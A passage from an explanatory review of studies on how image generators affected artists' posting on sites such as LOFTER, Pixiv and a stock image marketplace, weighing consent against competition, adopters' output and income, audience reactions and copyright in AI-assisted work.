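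The method assumes that posting by artists who joined at different times would otherwise have changed in the same way. But the comparison period was several months earlier, so anything else that changed in between could affect the result. Huang and colleagues therefore also looked for a sudden change in posting on the date of each decision, and compared the same artists' posting with their posting in the same months of the previous year. In both checks, posting fell on LOFTER and rose on Graffiti Kingdom. The researchers also found that five competing Chinese sites had made no decisions about AI at the time.

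Posting fell on LOFTER and rose on Graffiti Kingdom, which is evidence against a general slump in posting by Chinese artists, because a slump would have lowered both. But some artists had accounts on both sites, and those angry with LOFTER in March may have posted more on Graffiti Kingdom. Part of Graffiti Kingdom's gain could therefore be due to LOFTER's mistake rather than the ban.

### How much posting changed, and for how long

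The researchers' main measure is the logarithm of the number of posts plus one. Adding one avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it makes the results hard to read as percentages. An artist who goes from one post a month to none lowers the measure by 0.69, while one who goes from ten to nine lowers it by only about 0.10. Huang and colleagues estimated these changes over six months:

| Month after the decision | LOFTER | Graffiti Kingdom |
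|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.094 | +0.028 |
| 2 | −0.117 | +0.027 |
| 3 | −0.096 | +0.020 |
| 4 | −0.091 | +0.021 |
| 5 | −0.083 | +0.025 |
| 6 | −0.077 | +0.032 |

On this measure, LOFTER's fall was between two and five times as large as Graffiti Kingdom's rise, and corresponds to a drop of about 7 to 11 per cent in the number of posts plus one. The percentage drop in posts themselves could be much larger, because most members post nothing in a typical month. The researchers' Poisson estimates of that drop are 23 per cent in the first month, 45 per cent in the second and 44 per cent in the third.

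By the second month, the share of artists who posted anything at all was about 6.5 percentage points lower on LOFTER than the comparison would predict, and about 1.4 points higher on Graffiti Kingdom.

People quote very different figures for this study, probably because they rely on different measures of the same behaviour by artists in March 2023. Lin, citing an early draft from 2023, gives a fall of 40 to 50 per cent. Fu gave a figure of "more than 15%" in a February 2026 talk, according to the summary in Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). That figure matches another version of the logarithm measure, limited to three months, in which the fall reaches 0.17.

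The decline in publishing on LOFTER was still significant in the sixth month, and had shrunk by only about a third from its peak, even though the company had removed the generator within two days. One reason may be that the tool was never artists' main concern. According to the Marketing Science Institute, only 7 per cent of the complaints that the researchers analysed were about the tool itself, and the rest expressed wider worries about AI.

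Graffiti Kingdom's ban seems to have led its artists to post more at first, but the evidence on whether the increase lasted is mixed. In the six-month estimates above, the rise is significant in every month. In several of the three-month versions, including the Poisson one, it had disappeared by the third month, and Fu described in the talk a boost that lasted about two months. Even a small rise is notable because the site was rejecting AI images that it would previously have counted as uploads.

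On LOFTER, popular artists, artists who also used other sites, and artists who disliked AI cut back on publishing more than other members did. This was bad for LOFTER because popular artists attract visitors and artists with accounts elsewhere can leave most easily.

### Posting less on one site

Most of the artists in these studies posted less on the site that had upset them but kept their accounts. On Unsplash, the difference in departures was less than one percentage point, while the estimated difference in uploads was more than a third. On DeviantArt, Lin found no clear difference in departures among the observable accounts. Some members who deleted their DeviantArt accounts before the data were collected may have kept posting elsewhere.

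There is less evidence that artists were leaving the internet. Neither DeviantArt's artists nor Unsplash's photographers measurably changed how much they posted on Instagram. On LOFTER, artists with accounts on other sites cut back the most, as one would expect if people withdraw from a site more readily when they can show their work elsewhere.

The three studies found that successful artists cut back more than others on LOFTER and Unsplash but not on DeviantArt, possibly because the studies sampled different kinds of artists. Lin included only people whose work DeviantArt had already featured, so even the lowest of the three groups had some standing on the site. The LOFTER data include many casual members who rarely post, and Unsplash has both professionals and amateurs. A difference between well-known artists and beginners may not appear among artists who are all fairly well known.

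Withdrawing from one site does little to keep pictures out of training data. Many of DeviantArt's artists also posted the same work to Instagram, and they kept posting there at about the same rate after DreamUp arrived. Meta trained its image generator on public Instagram photos, so it probably used the paintings these artists kept off DeviantArt.

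## Whether artists pull back over consent or over competition

Artists who post less on a site that adopts AI may object to the use of their pictures as training data, or they may be losing their audience to AI images. Asking permission and paying the artists who agree could bring back some of the missing pictures if the problem is consent. Those measures would not be enough if artists are losing their audience, because a generator trained only on licensed pictures can still fill a site with images that viewers look at instead.

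Artists posted less on DeviantArt, Unsplash and LOFTER after decisions by the sites themselves, so they may have been reacting to a breach of trust as well as to new competitors. Artists faced competition more directly when an outside company released a generator that was unusually good at anime pictures, and when a stock image marketplace began selling AI images in some categories but not others.

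### NovelAI's launch and the illustrators of Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for anime and manga-style art, with more than 100 million registered users in 2024. Its members had less reason than DeviantArt's to punish the site, because Pixiv did not build the image generator that NovelAI launched on October 3, 2022. The generator cost as little as $10 a month and soon dominated this kind of art. By July 2025, about 360,000 posts on Pixiv carried a NovelAI tag, compared with about 12,000 for Midjourney and 11,000 for DALL-E.

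Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used the launch to compare illustrators with comic artists. In November 2022, AI images made up about 22 per cent of new illustration posts but only 4 per cent of comics. A comic has to show the same character across panels, which the generator did badly. When it was given the same prompt twice for a character in a business suit playing the guitar, it changed the shirt buttons and the guitar's fittings.

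The study covers almost the whole site rather than a selection of featured artists. It includes 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch ("incumbents"). The analysis runs from April 2021 to March 2023, including six months after the launch.

Illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent fewer posts than expected from the comic artists' record, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 per cent. The average illustrator posted 1.56 times a month, so this is about two fewer posts a year. When Kim and colleagues left out posts flagged as AI-generated, the fall was 11.3 per cent.

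These figures describe artists who kept posting. The researchers tracked each artist only from the first month with a post to the last, so an illustrator who quit for good in October 2022 drops out of the data after that month instead of counting as posting nothing. They also collected the posts in December 2023, after some artists had left Pixiv in protest. If illustrators were more likely than comic artists to leave, the total effect was larger than 10 per cent.

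### Artists who sell, and artists who post the most

Uploads fell by 14.3 per cent among commercial illustrators, who linked to a shop or subscription page in at least half of their posts, and by 9.4 per cent among other illustrators. This seems to support the competition explanation, since people who sell their work lose the most when their audience shrinks.

However, Kim and colleagues compared commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, who posted more after the launch than other comic artists did. Their published coefficients imply these changes, all relative to comic artists without commercial links.

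| | Comic artists | Illustrators | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commercial links | 0 (baseline) | −9.4% | −9.4% |
| With commercial links | +12.1% | −3.9% | −14.3% |

Illustrators who sold their work kept up their posting better than those who did not. The gap between illustrators and comic artists is wider among sellers only because commercial comic artists became more active, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Comic artists often upload samples to advertise the books they sell at conventions, and conventions were recovering from the pandemic in those months.

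The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators, who had posted more than about 12 times a month, cut back by about 15 per cent. The middle groups cut back by 7 to 10 per cent, while the least active half posted about 7 per cent more than expected. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. The pattern could also be partly due to artists dropping out of the data, since occasional posters who become discouraged are likely to stop altogether, leaving only the keener ones to be counted.

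The researchers argue that earlier studies found larger falls because they sampled productive and popular artists. Popularity may well matter, but productivity does not explain the larger fall on DeviantArt, where the digital artists in Lin's study posted slightly less often than the average Pixiv illustrator.

### Fewer bookmarks for each picture

Pixiv records the date when a user bookmarks a picture to save it to a personal collection, so Kim and colleagues could count each picture's new bookmarks every month. After the launch, bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28 to 32 per cent relative to comics.

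Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in August 2022, two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to that month's Comic Market, an unusually large convention for self-published work. But the later drop was large and lasted for months, and AI images were popular enough to have caused it. In the first three months after upload, an AI illustration averaged 63 bookmarks a month and a human-made one 75.

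The researchers then asked whether artists lost more where AI images were more common. Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art, so they sorted posts by franchise, such as *Pokémon* or *Naruto*. For each franchise they calculated

crowding = AI illustrations per month after the launch ÷ all illustrations per month before it,

and counted only AI images from new accounts. The video game *Genshin Impact* was among the most crowded franchises, while *Jujutsu Kaisen* had almost no AI images.

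Crowding was strongly related to bookmarks but only weakly related to uploads. A crowding score of 0.5 means one new AI illustration for every two illustrations posted before. The estimates imply that a franchise with that score would have about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks per illustration than a franchise with no AI images, but only about 7 per cent fewer uploads by illustrators. The upload result is also not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.075).

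AI images clearly took attention from human-made illustrations, but it is less clear that this made artists post less. If it had, uploads should have fallen much more for *Genshin Impact* than for franchises with few AI images. Many fan artists may accept a smaller audience because they enjoy drawing the characters.

The franchise pattern does not rule out consent as a motive either. The researchers point out that the number of AI images of a franchise depends partly on how many pictures of it were available for training, and on whether someone has released a model specialised in it. *Genshin Impact* artists may therefore have had both more competitors and more reason to resent the use of their work.

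### Moving to less crowded subjects

Some illustrators changed what they drew or how they labelled it. Kim and colleagues looked at the 15 per cent of illustrators who had most often used tags that later became common on AI images. Before the launch, about a fifth of the tags these artists used were among those that later became the most crowded. Afterwards that share fell by about 2 percentage points, while it rose slightly among other illustrators.

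The 15 per cent of illustrators who worked in the most crowded franchises also began to draw from a wider range of them. Someone who had drawn only *Pokémon* might add *Naruto*. The change was small, about 0.06 extra franchises a month compared with other illustrators, or one more in every 17 months of posting.

Both changes fit the competition explanation. An artist who wants to be found has a reason to move away from subjects that AI images have filled, but switching subjects would not stop a scraper, which can copy a *Naruto* picture as easily as a *Pokémon* one. Part of the shift might have happened anyway, because the researchers selected artists who had used certain tags or franchises unusually often, and people with unusual habits tend to drift back towards the average.

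### Who posted the AI images

Only 0.49 per cent of Pixiv's incumbent illustrators and 0.27 per cent of its incumbent comic artists switched to posting mainly AI images in the six months after the launch. These figures leave out anyone who used AI for a rough sketch or a background without flagging the post. Newer members, frequent posters and people who drew original characters were more likely to switch.

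Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 per cent of the AI images. On average, they uploaded 15 posts a month, roughly ten times as many as illustrators who had joined before it.

Wei and Tyson (2024) describe these accounts in more detail in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*. They collected 15.2 million Pixiv posts from January 2022 to early January 2024, about 2.5 million of which carried the AI label. The job and gender figures below cover only people who chose to share that information.

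| | AI accounts | Human artists' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Men, among those stating a gender | 80% | 50% |
| Work in information technology | 14% | 5% |
| Works uploaded on the same day as the previous one | 55% | 20% |
| Works with no caption | 42% | 29% |
| Works linking to Fanbox before May 2023 | 16.4% | 5% |

Fanbox is Pixiv's subscription service, so many of the new accounts were competing for paying subscribers as well as attention. The median AI account had uploaded five works in total, compared with four for the median human artist, so a minority of very heavy uploaders must account for the high monthly average.

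AI images increased the number of new works on Pixiv by about half, but Wei and Tyson found no matching rise in views or comments, so more pictures were sharing about the same amount of attention. The pressure on artists was uneven because AI images were concentrated in adult content and pictures of female characters, and few showed male characters. The typical AI image had more views than the typical human-made one, but human-made pictures still far outdid AI images among the most-viewed 1 per cent of works.

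If artists posted less mainly because they were losing attention, those with modest audiences should have cut back most. Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether they did, because the study grouped artists by how much they posted rather than by popularity.

Wei and Tyson also found that older accounts stayed about as active as before, which seems to conflict with a 10 per cent fall among illustrators. But they had no comparison group, and accounts move into the older age groups over time, which can hide a decline in how much each artist posts. They found about 4 per cent fewer new human artists in the first four months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022.

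In May 2023, after complaints from human artists, Pixiv banned the use of AI to imitate a particular artist's style and barred AI content from Fanbox, its subscription service. The number of new creators then recovered. Artists might have welcomed the ban on imitation because it protected their styles, or the Fanbox rule because it removed competitors for subscribers.

### A marketplace that let AI images into some categories

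In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large, unnamed stock image marketplace. Its customers are mostly businesses, journalists and bloggers who need a picture for an article or a pamphlet. They pay by subscription, every image costs the same, and its creator receives a third of the net price.

In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It put the policy into effect about six months later, but kept AI images out of branded content because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market and compared ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with brand names such as Starbucks and Chanel. Their data covered 1,841 keywords, 3.3 million images and about 62,000 artists.

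This design separates the two explanations better than the studies of DeviantArt and LOFTER do. The marketplace develops its own AI tools, which may have angered its sellers. But angry sellers could have stopped supplying pictures of Starbucks as readily as pictures of tennis balls. Comparing the two kinds of picture removes any effect of anger that was equal for both, so most of the remaining difference should come from actual or expected competition.

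Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave updated estimates in a talk at Northwestern University.

| Change in ordinary markets relative to branded ones | 2025 paper | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| Images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists supplying images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

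The 2025 percentages are approximate because the paper analyses the logarithm of each count plus one. The 39 per cent rise in total sales given in its introduction is the logarithmic coefficient, which converts to about 48 per cent. Several figures changed considerably within a year, so the directions are more reliable than the sizes.

After AI images arrived, buyers bought more images in total but fewer human-made ones, and each new human-made image became less likely to sell. The quality of human-made images had not dropped, at least by a measure that predicts from an image's content whether it would have sold before AI images arrived. Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers were replacing human-made images with AI ones.

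After AI-generated images entered the market, sales of human-made images became concentrated among fewer sellers, which suggests that some who left had been selling well. Goldberg's description of the effect on sellers in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," therefore oversimplifies, even with "good" meaning likely to sell as a stock image.

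Goldberg and Lam report totals for each market and do not follow individual sellers, so the fall in human-made images combines people who left with people who adopted AI. A photographer who switched entirely to AI would count as one fewer artist working without it, even if that person was uploading more than ever.

In the months just after the announcement, the policy was not yet in effect and there were few AI images to compete with. But the supply of human-made images in ordinary markets had already dropped by about 14 per cent, which was most of the eventual fall. Sellers probably expected competition and stopped investing in pictures that might not sell, although freely available generators may already have been taking some of their customers.

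According to Goldberg, the remaining human-made images moved into niches, while AI images clustered around similar content. Illustrators on Pixiv had also moved away from crowded subjects.

### Whether comic artists are a fair comparison

The Pixiv results depend on the assumption that, without NovelAI, illustrators' uploads would have changed in the same way as comic artists'. The two groups' uploads followed similar trends in the eight months before the launch, which supports this assumption. But comic artists were also exposed to AI. It reached 4 per cent of comics, and for about a fifth of the comic artists, illustrations had made up more than 40 per cent of their posts. If AI discouraged comic artists too, the true fall among illustrators was larger than the estimated 10 per cent.

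Other problems work in the opposite direction and could make illustrators appear to have cut back more than they did. Viewers who were tired of AI illustrations may have spent more time on comics, and comic artists with growing audiences would have had a reason to post more. The recovery of conventions could have given them another.

The comparison also cancels out any resentment that both groups felt equally, since scrapers could copy comics as easily as illustrations. The 10 per cent may therefore leave out much of the effect of consent. But illustrators probably resented training more, because a model could imitate a single picture much better than a comic. Any extra resentment would remain in the estimate, along with the effect of competition.

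### Weighing the two explanations

Lin found no significant loss of views or downloads per picture on DeviantArt, which seems to contradict the Pixiv result. In slides from January 2025, Lin concludes that "fear of future competition or anger" is the more likely reason artists posted less.

Lin's estimates make a loss of attention as large as Pixiv's unlikely, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Favourites are the closest equivalent to Pixiv's bookmarks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for favourites per picture runs from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 12 per cent. Lin's featured artists may also have been less vulnerable, since on Pixiv the most popular human-made pictures held up best against AI.

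The best evidence that artists pull back over consent comes from places where there was little new competition. Unsplash's photographers appear to have begun uploading less two years before image generators became popular, although that estimate is uncertain. On LOFTER, a tool for generating pictures existed for only two days, but artists were still posting less six months later, and the tool's pictures cannot have taken their audience for that long.

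The best evidence for competition comes from the marketplace, where markets can be compared on the same site and under the same owner. Pixiv provides the clearest evidence that AI images take viewers' attention, but crowding is only weakly linked to uploads, which suggests that lost attention explains only part of the fall in posting.

Fear of future competition fits partly under both the consent and competition explanations. An illustrator may keep a painting offline because a model trained on it could later reduce their commissions. Requiring permission would help because the illustrator could refuse. Payment would help only if it exceeded the income the illustrator expected to lose. Neither would stop a developer from training a competing model on other people's pictures.

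I expect that permission and payment would bring back some artists on sites that had trained on their work without asking, but very few of those who stopped supplying stock photographs. The researchers' proposals divide in the same way. Lin suggests a market in which artists decide whether to sell training rights. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human-made work and limits on mass uploads, which would protect an artist's audience without changing what developers may train on.

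### A test that would separate them

A site could separate the causes by changing its training rules and its display rules at different times. For example, a portfolio platform that bans AI images and trains on its members' work by default could start asking permission and paying those who agree, while keeping the ban. Another platform that never trains on members' work could begin to admit AI images.

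| Change | If artists care about consent | If artists care about competition |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and payment for training, with AI images still banned | Posting rises | Posting hardly changes |
| AI images admitted, with still no training on members' work | Posting hardly changes | Posting falls |

The platform should offer the new training terms to a randomly chosen half of its artists first, so that the other half shows what would have happened without them. The payment should not depend on how many pictures an artist uploads, or some artists would post filler to earn more. Another group that receives the right to refuse but no money would show whether artists want control or income. The researchers would also need to count artists who had already left, since the new terms are meant to win them back.

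Two changes at ArtStation come close to a natural experiment on part of this question. The site's new owner turned on the NoAI tag for everyone some weeks before the site began hiding images declared as AI-made. If artists posted more between the two changes, concern about consent would be a likely reason. A further rise after the second change would suggest that competition mattered too. The result would still be uncertain, because the new owner had taken over just before the first change and many artists may have been waiting to see whether it would keep its promises.

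## Whether artists who adopt the tools gain from it

An illustrator who starts using an image generator may finish more pictures, win more praise from viewers, find fresher ideas or earn more money. One of these gains doesn't guarantee another. For example, an illustrator who makes twice as many covers at half the fee per cover earns no more than before.

The evidence on artists' output is much better than the evidence on their income, because art sites show how many pictures people post and how viewers react, but rarely what clients pay.

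### A study of 5,800 adopters

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, *PNAS Nexus*, March 2024) is an early study of artists who took up image generators. It used more than 4 million works by over 50,000 members of a large art-sharing site, and identified about 5,800 of those members as AI users.

Zhou and Lee relied on members' disclosures to identify which artists had adopted AI. They treated everything posted before January 2021, when the first DALL-E appeared, as made without AI. Among later posts, they counted as AI-made any picture whose title or tags included terms such as "Midjourney" or "AI-generated", and any picture posted to the site's AI art communities. They used the date of an artist's first such post as the date of adoption. They then used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with artists who never adopted AI or had not yet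 done so.

| Measure | Change among adopters, relative to other artists |
|---|---|
| Pictures posted per month | Up 50% in the month of adoption and about 100% in the next, then settling near 25% |
| Favourites per view | Up from 2% to 3% by the sixth month |
| Average novelty of subject matter | Down |
| Novelty of the most unusual subjects | Up, with borderline significance |
| Novelty of visual style | Down, for both the average and the most unusual work |

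The average adopter posted about 7 extra pictures in the first month and 15 in the second, which implies that these artists were already posting around 14 a month. By comparison, the AI users in Lin's DeviantArt study averaged just over five.

Part of the jump in the first month comes from the method because, as in Lin's study, artists counted as adopters only once they had posted an AI picture. This affects the later figure of 25 per cent less.

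Selection is harder to deal with. Someone who has rediscovered a love of making pictures is likely both to post more and to try new software, and a study would then mistake the effect of enthusiasm for the effect of the software. Zhou and Lee raise this possibility. They built an artificial comparison group whose earlier record closely matched that of the adopters, and the results held. But most adopters had only about three months of data before adoption, and a burst of interest that began in the same month as the AI use would not show up in any record of past posting.

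Similarly, Lin's study found that DeviantArt's AI users posted 55 per cent more than expected. Adopters clearly post more, though it is less certain how much of the increase the tools caused.

### More favourites for each view

If 1,000 people view a picture and 20 mark it as a favourite, its favourite rate is 2 per cent. The rate for adopters' pictures rose to 3 per cent, although the difference was not significant in the first three months.

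The rate of favourites per view can rise even if a picture gets fewer favourites. If an adopter's typical picture dropped from 1,000 views to 600 while the rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, it would get 18 favourites instead of 20. The audience may also have changed, because many adopters posted in AI art communities, whose members presumably like AI images. Artists who tried a generator, got a poor response and stopped posting have no pictures to measure in the sixth month, so the later figures cover only those who kept posting.

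On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that AI illustrations drew somewhat fewer bookmarks than human-made ones. But the AI and human-made illustrations mostly came from different people, whereas Zhou and Lee followed the same artists before and after they adopted AI. Both results can be true if adopters improved from a modest starting point.

Zhou and Lee also suggest that AI spreads recognition more evenly. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number of favourites and 1 when one person receives them all. The coefficient was 0.794 for adopters, 0.824 for artists who would adopt later, and 0.807 for those who never did. These gaps are small, and the one between adopters and artists who never adopted is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.067).

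### Whether the pictures are more original

To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee had one AI model write a short description of each picture and another turn the description into a list of numbers, then calculated how far each picture was from everything posted earlier. A knight fighting a dragon would score low, because the site has thousands of them, while a knight repairing a washing machine would score higher. They compared visual style in a similar way, using the images themselves.

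By this measure, adopters' typical pictures became more alike, though a few were more unusual than before. Adopters whose subjects became more novel tended to see the largest rise in favourites per view, whether or not their earlier work had been original. Artists who already had the most distinctive visual styles benefited most from new subjects, but viewers responded less well when these artists made their styles even more distinctive. These are correlations, so they don't show that an adopter would become more popular by choosing more novel subjects.

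Generators may help artists have better ideas, or only help them try more of them. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023, matching adopters with similar artists who did not use AI. They counted how many of the most unusual pictures each group had made. If all the pictures were placed on a map, with similar subjects close together, these would be the ones touching a rubber band stretched around the whole set.

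Zhou and colleagues found that artists who adopted generators made about 2.2 per cent more unusual pictures than the comparison group. When the researchers recalculated the result as if adopters had posted no more than anyone else, adopters fell 2.1 per cent behind. A smaller share of their pictures was unusual, but they had made up for this by posting more. The researchers found no evidence that working with a generator helped artists come up with better ideas, beyond letting them produce more.

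The increase came mainly from artists who had explored few subjects before adopting AI and then posted far more. Those who had already explored widely hardly changed how much they posted and gained little on this measure. Unusual pictures also came from a wider group of adopters over time. The top tenth of adopters made nearly 35 per cent of these pictures before image generators arrived and about 23 per cent by the end of 2023.

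A picture can be unusual without being good, and the one of the knight with the washing machine may just be silly. The site also caters to hobbyists, so a professional who makes ten careful pictures a year may have a very different experience.

### An experiment with a time limit

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who gets the tool. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recruited 219 professional and student artists in China, who each illustrated two passages from well-known novels. Everyone worked without AI on the first picture. For the second, 168 could use Tiamat, a Chinese image generator, while a randomly chosen 51 again worked without AI. The artists had 150 minutes for each picture and could win up to 10,000 yuan. At least five experts scored every picture without knowing who had made it or how.

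The average picture reached a score of 53 out of 100 in 15 minutes with AI, compared with an hour without it. The advantage then shrank, because AI-assisted pictures stopped improving measurably after about an hour. Artists with access to the tool finished 24 minutes sooner on average. Their final pictures scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI weakened the artists' motivation, emphasising that 36 per cent of the adopters did worse with AI and that most of these also stopped earlier. But an artist's scores vary from one picture to the next, so roughly half would have done worse the second time even if AI had made no difference. The stopping times are better evidence. Without AI, most artists worked up to the time limit, but with it a second group stopped at around 60 minutes, just when extra effort stopped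 helping.

The experiment is evidence that AI saves time at about the same quality, at least for a short illustration made with 2024 tools. It also suggests that AI narrows the differences between artists. In the control group, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43), but this link almost disappeared among adopters (0.13).

Training in art still helps. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople using the same kind of tool, and the artists got better results. They wrote longer prompts with more references to style, genre and medium, but were no better at choosing among their generated images. Artists' visual knowledge therefore seems to keep much of its value when a model does the rendering, while drawing skill loses some. An illustrator known for excellent drawing could save time with AI and still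 lose ground to colleagues who draw less well.

Some professionals get no saving from the tools. An illustrator quoted in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) had tried several for still images and short animations, but they "consistently failed to produce useable results". Even in the experiment, about a fifth of the artists offered the generator did not use it.

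### From saved time to income

Suppose an illustrator charges £200 for a picture that takes ten hours, and AI cuts the work to eight. The hourly rate rises from £20 to £25. If the client knows about the saving and offers £160, the rate falls back to £20, and the illustrator has to find more commissions to earn the same total.

Clients seem to be pressing for lower prices. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (November 2026) reported a survey by the Association of Illustrators that found "lost commissions, tighter budgets, changing briefs". Artists who work faster with the tools may still be competing for less money overall.

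In the stock image marketplace studied by Goldberg and Lam, new images increased faster than sales, so the average picture probably sold less often. Sellers who could produce many pictures cheaply may still have gained.

Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026), which has the largest sample, surveyed more than 150,000 working creatives and combined their answers with data from Contra, a marketplace for freelancers, to examine both adoption and earnings. Payment records are useful because people often misremember what they earned. But Contra wants freelancers to believe they can do well there, and it also uses its members to evaluate AI models, so it benefits from interest in AI work.

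The marketplace Contra advertises that its creatives earn 26 times more per project than those on other marketplaces. The difference may only reflect larger projects, such as a whole website instead of one drawing. Contra also cites over a million members and more than $120 million in verified earnings. The average is around $120 per member, so most have probably earned little or nothing through the site. Since the members include engineers, writers and marketers, these figures are a poor guide to what a typical illustrator would gain by adopting AI.

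Comparing the earnings of artists who use AI with those who don't could also overstate its benefit. In Adobe's June 2026 survey, mid-career professionals and people already making money from their work were among the most enthusiastic about AI. If these groups also use it more, adopters will earn more than other artists on average even if AI has added nothing to their income.

A more independent source shows that many things besides AI affect artists' pay. CREATe's *New Report* (2024) describes a survey of 1,451 British visual artists by researchers at a University of Glasgow centre, funded by an artists' rights organisation. Those whose main occupation was art had a median self-employed income of £12,500, 47.5 per cent less in real terms than in 2010. The researchers attributed much of the fall to Brexit and the pandemic, and image generators were widely available for only a small part of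 the period, which ended in 2023. The researchers did not compare artists who used AI with those who didn't.

AI skills may help some people get hired. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* found that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026, and that medium-sized and large employers were most interested in AI skills. However, Adobe sells AI tools, and job postings don't show whether AI skills raise pay. Envato, which sells stock media and design assets, found that only one in four users of AI tools see a financial benefit.

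### How audiences and collectors respond

Artists who adopt the tools also have to find people who want the finished work. For *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* in Scientific American, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 American adults how they would feel if they discovered that AI alone had made their favourite work of art. About 62 per cent would like it less, 32 per cent would feel the same, and nearly 5 per cent would like it more. The favourites included novels, songs, television shows and paintings.

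That question concerned work with no human involvement, so the answers are weak evidence of how people see an illustrator who generates a background. Respondents also said whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. Thirteen per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no, while 42 per cent would accept them only if they gave the AI significant guidance. More than half would therefore accept someone like P14, the Chinese hobbyist who draws the sketch and repaints the model's mistakes. The sample is small, and people who like a picture may not act on what they said in a survey.

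Galleries report little demand. In February 2026 Artsy, an online art marketplace, surveyed more than 300 gallery professionals about AI.

| What the gallery professionals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI rarely comes up with collectors | 41% |
| Collectors actively avoid work made with AI assistance | 16% |
| Collectors are curious but do not necessarily buy | 15% |
| AI-generated art is a legitimate new medium | 9% |
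| None of the gallery's artists use AI in their practice | 61% |

Artsy surveyed galleries, not collectors, and notes that people often buy AI art outside the gallery system. The respondents also disagreed about what AI art is. Twenty-two per cent reserved the term for work generated from prompts or with a mainly AI-generated composition, 16 per cent applied it to anything that AI "meaningfully shapes", and 28 per cent had no definition. Galleries could therefore disagree about whether David Salle's oil paintings over printed AI backgrounds count as AI art. Shaheen and Gierhart (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Art Market* that this confusion could lead galleries to misrepresent a work when its use of AI affects its value.

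Digital art has also fallen from 14 to 9 per cent of collectors' spending on fine art, according to a survey for Art Basel and the bank UBS, reported by Fulton (2026) in *As Art Basel Opens in Miami, Digital Art Faces a Test*. The fair has nonetheless expanded its digital section in Miami from 12 exhibitors to 21. The spending figures cover every kind of digital art, so the drop may have little to do with AI.

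In advertising, the benefit of using AI depends largely on whether people notice it. PPC Land describes a study by the advertising company Taboola in which AI-generated advertisements drew at least as many clicks as others. In separate research, readers who suspected that content was AI-made trusted it only half as much, and the advertisements beside it did 14 per cent worse. Advertisements differ greatly from paintings, but commercial illustrators work for advertisers, who have reason to worry about pictures that look generated.

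Artists may find it harder to hide their use of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to put machine-readable markers in synthetic images, and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. Art Basel explains that galleries will not have to label every work made or altered with AI. However, a client or rival with the right software may still be able to check a file for these markers.

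### Prizes, shows and contracts

*How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game* recounts how Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Space Opera Theater*, a picture made with Midjourney. The win angered many artists because they thought he had beaten people who had made their entries themselves. Another artist won a photography competition with an AI image but turned down the award, citing ethical concerns.

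Since then some organisers have excluded AI work. Under Comic-Con's ban, artists whose pictures are mainly AI-generated lose a chance to meet fans and publishers. They lose no sales, because the art show already prohibited selling such work. The ban at Getty Images keeps adopters from selling in a much larger market.

Private contracts can be stricter than exhibition rules. Peterson (2026) says in *Why brands are writing no-AI clauses into creator deals* that brands and the online creators they hire need to settle whether a contract forbids AI in any part of the process. If an illustrator signed a contract with such a ban, using a generator just to collect colour references could break it, even if nothing generated appeared in the finished picture.

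### Copyright in AI-assisted pictures

Artists can charge for a licence because copyright forbids others to use their pictures without permission. If the law doesn't protect a picture, a company can copy it for free, and a client who paid for an exclusive mascot can't stop a competitor from printing the same one.

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose maker named an AI system as its author. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over a generator's output to count as its authors.

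Shaheen and Gierhart explain that artists can still register a work that is partly AI-generated, but they must disclaim the generated parts. The leading example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with Midjourney illustrations. The Copyright Office accepted that the author owned the text and her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images. Anyone could therefore reuse one of the pictures, but not reproduce the whole book.

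Under this approach, copyright protects the figures Salle paints by hand, but it may protect the AI background beneath them only where the paint has changed it. An illustrator who uses AI for references and draws everything in the finished picture should lose no protection. Someone who sells unaltered output has almost no rights to license, and may breach a contract if it includes their promise to the client that they own the work.

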